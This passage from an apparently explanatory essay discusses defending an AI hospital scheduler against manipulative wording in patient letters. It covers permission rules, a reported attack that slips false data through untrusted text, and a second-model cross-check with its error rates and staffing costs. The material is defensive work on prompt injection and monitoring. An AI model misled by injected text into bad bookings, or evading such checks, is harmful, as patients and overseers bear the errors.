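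Permissions and information-flow rules limit the damage however the text is worded. The hospital could prevent the scheduler from requesting emergency beds, or rule that a patient's letter alone can't raise an appointment's priority. The scheduler could still pick a poor slot from those it may book. The rules also have to let some outside information through. In *APEX*'s example, an agent told to pay Alice has to look up her account number, so the payment legitimately depends on what a tool returns. *SPILLWAY* (2026) cites an attack that uses false data in untrusted text, and reports that it defeated most of the defences tested and that only CaMeL's strict policy withstood it.

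A different model could catch errors that the rules allow by reading the original letter, without seeing the first agent's summary, and choosing a booking itself. Suppose the wording misleads the scheduler 70% of the time and the second model 20% of the time. If errors are independent, both readings are wrong in 14% of cases, compared with 49% if the scheduler's model does both. The true figure would probably be higher than 14%, because models share weaknesses, as the partial transfer in Kaneko's tests showed.

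When the two readings disagree, a person has to decide. If each model misreads 5% of ordinary letters, staff would have to check roughly one letter in ten, and the hospital would also pay for a second model call on every letter. It could reduce the work by using second readings only for bookings that are expensive or hard to reverse.
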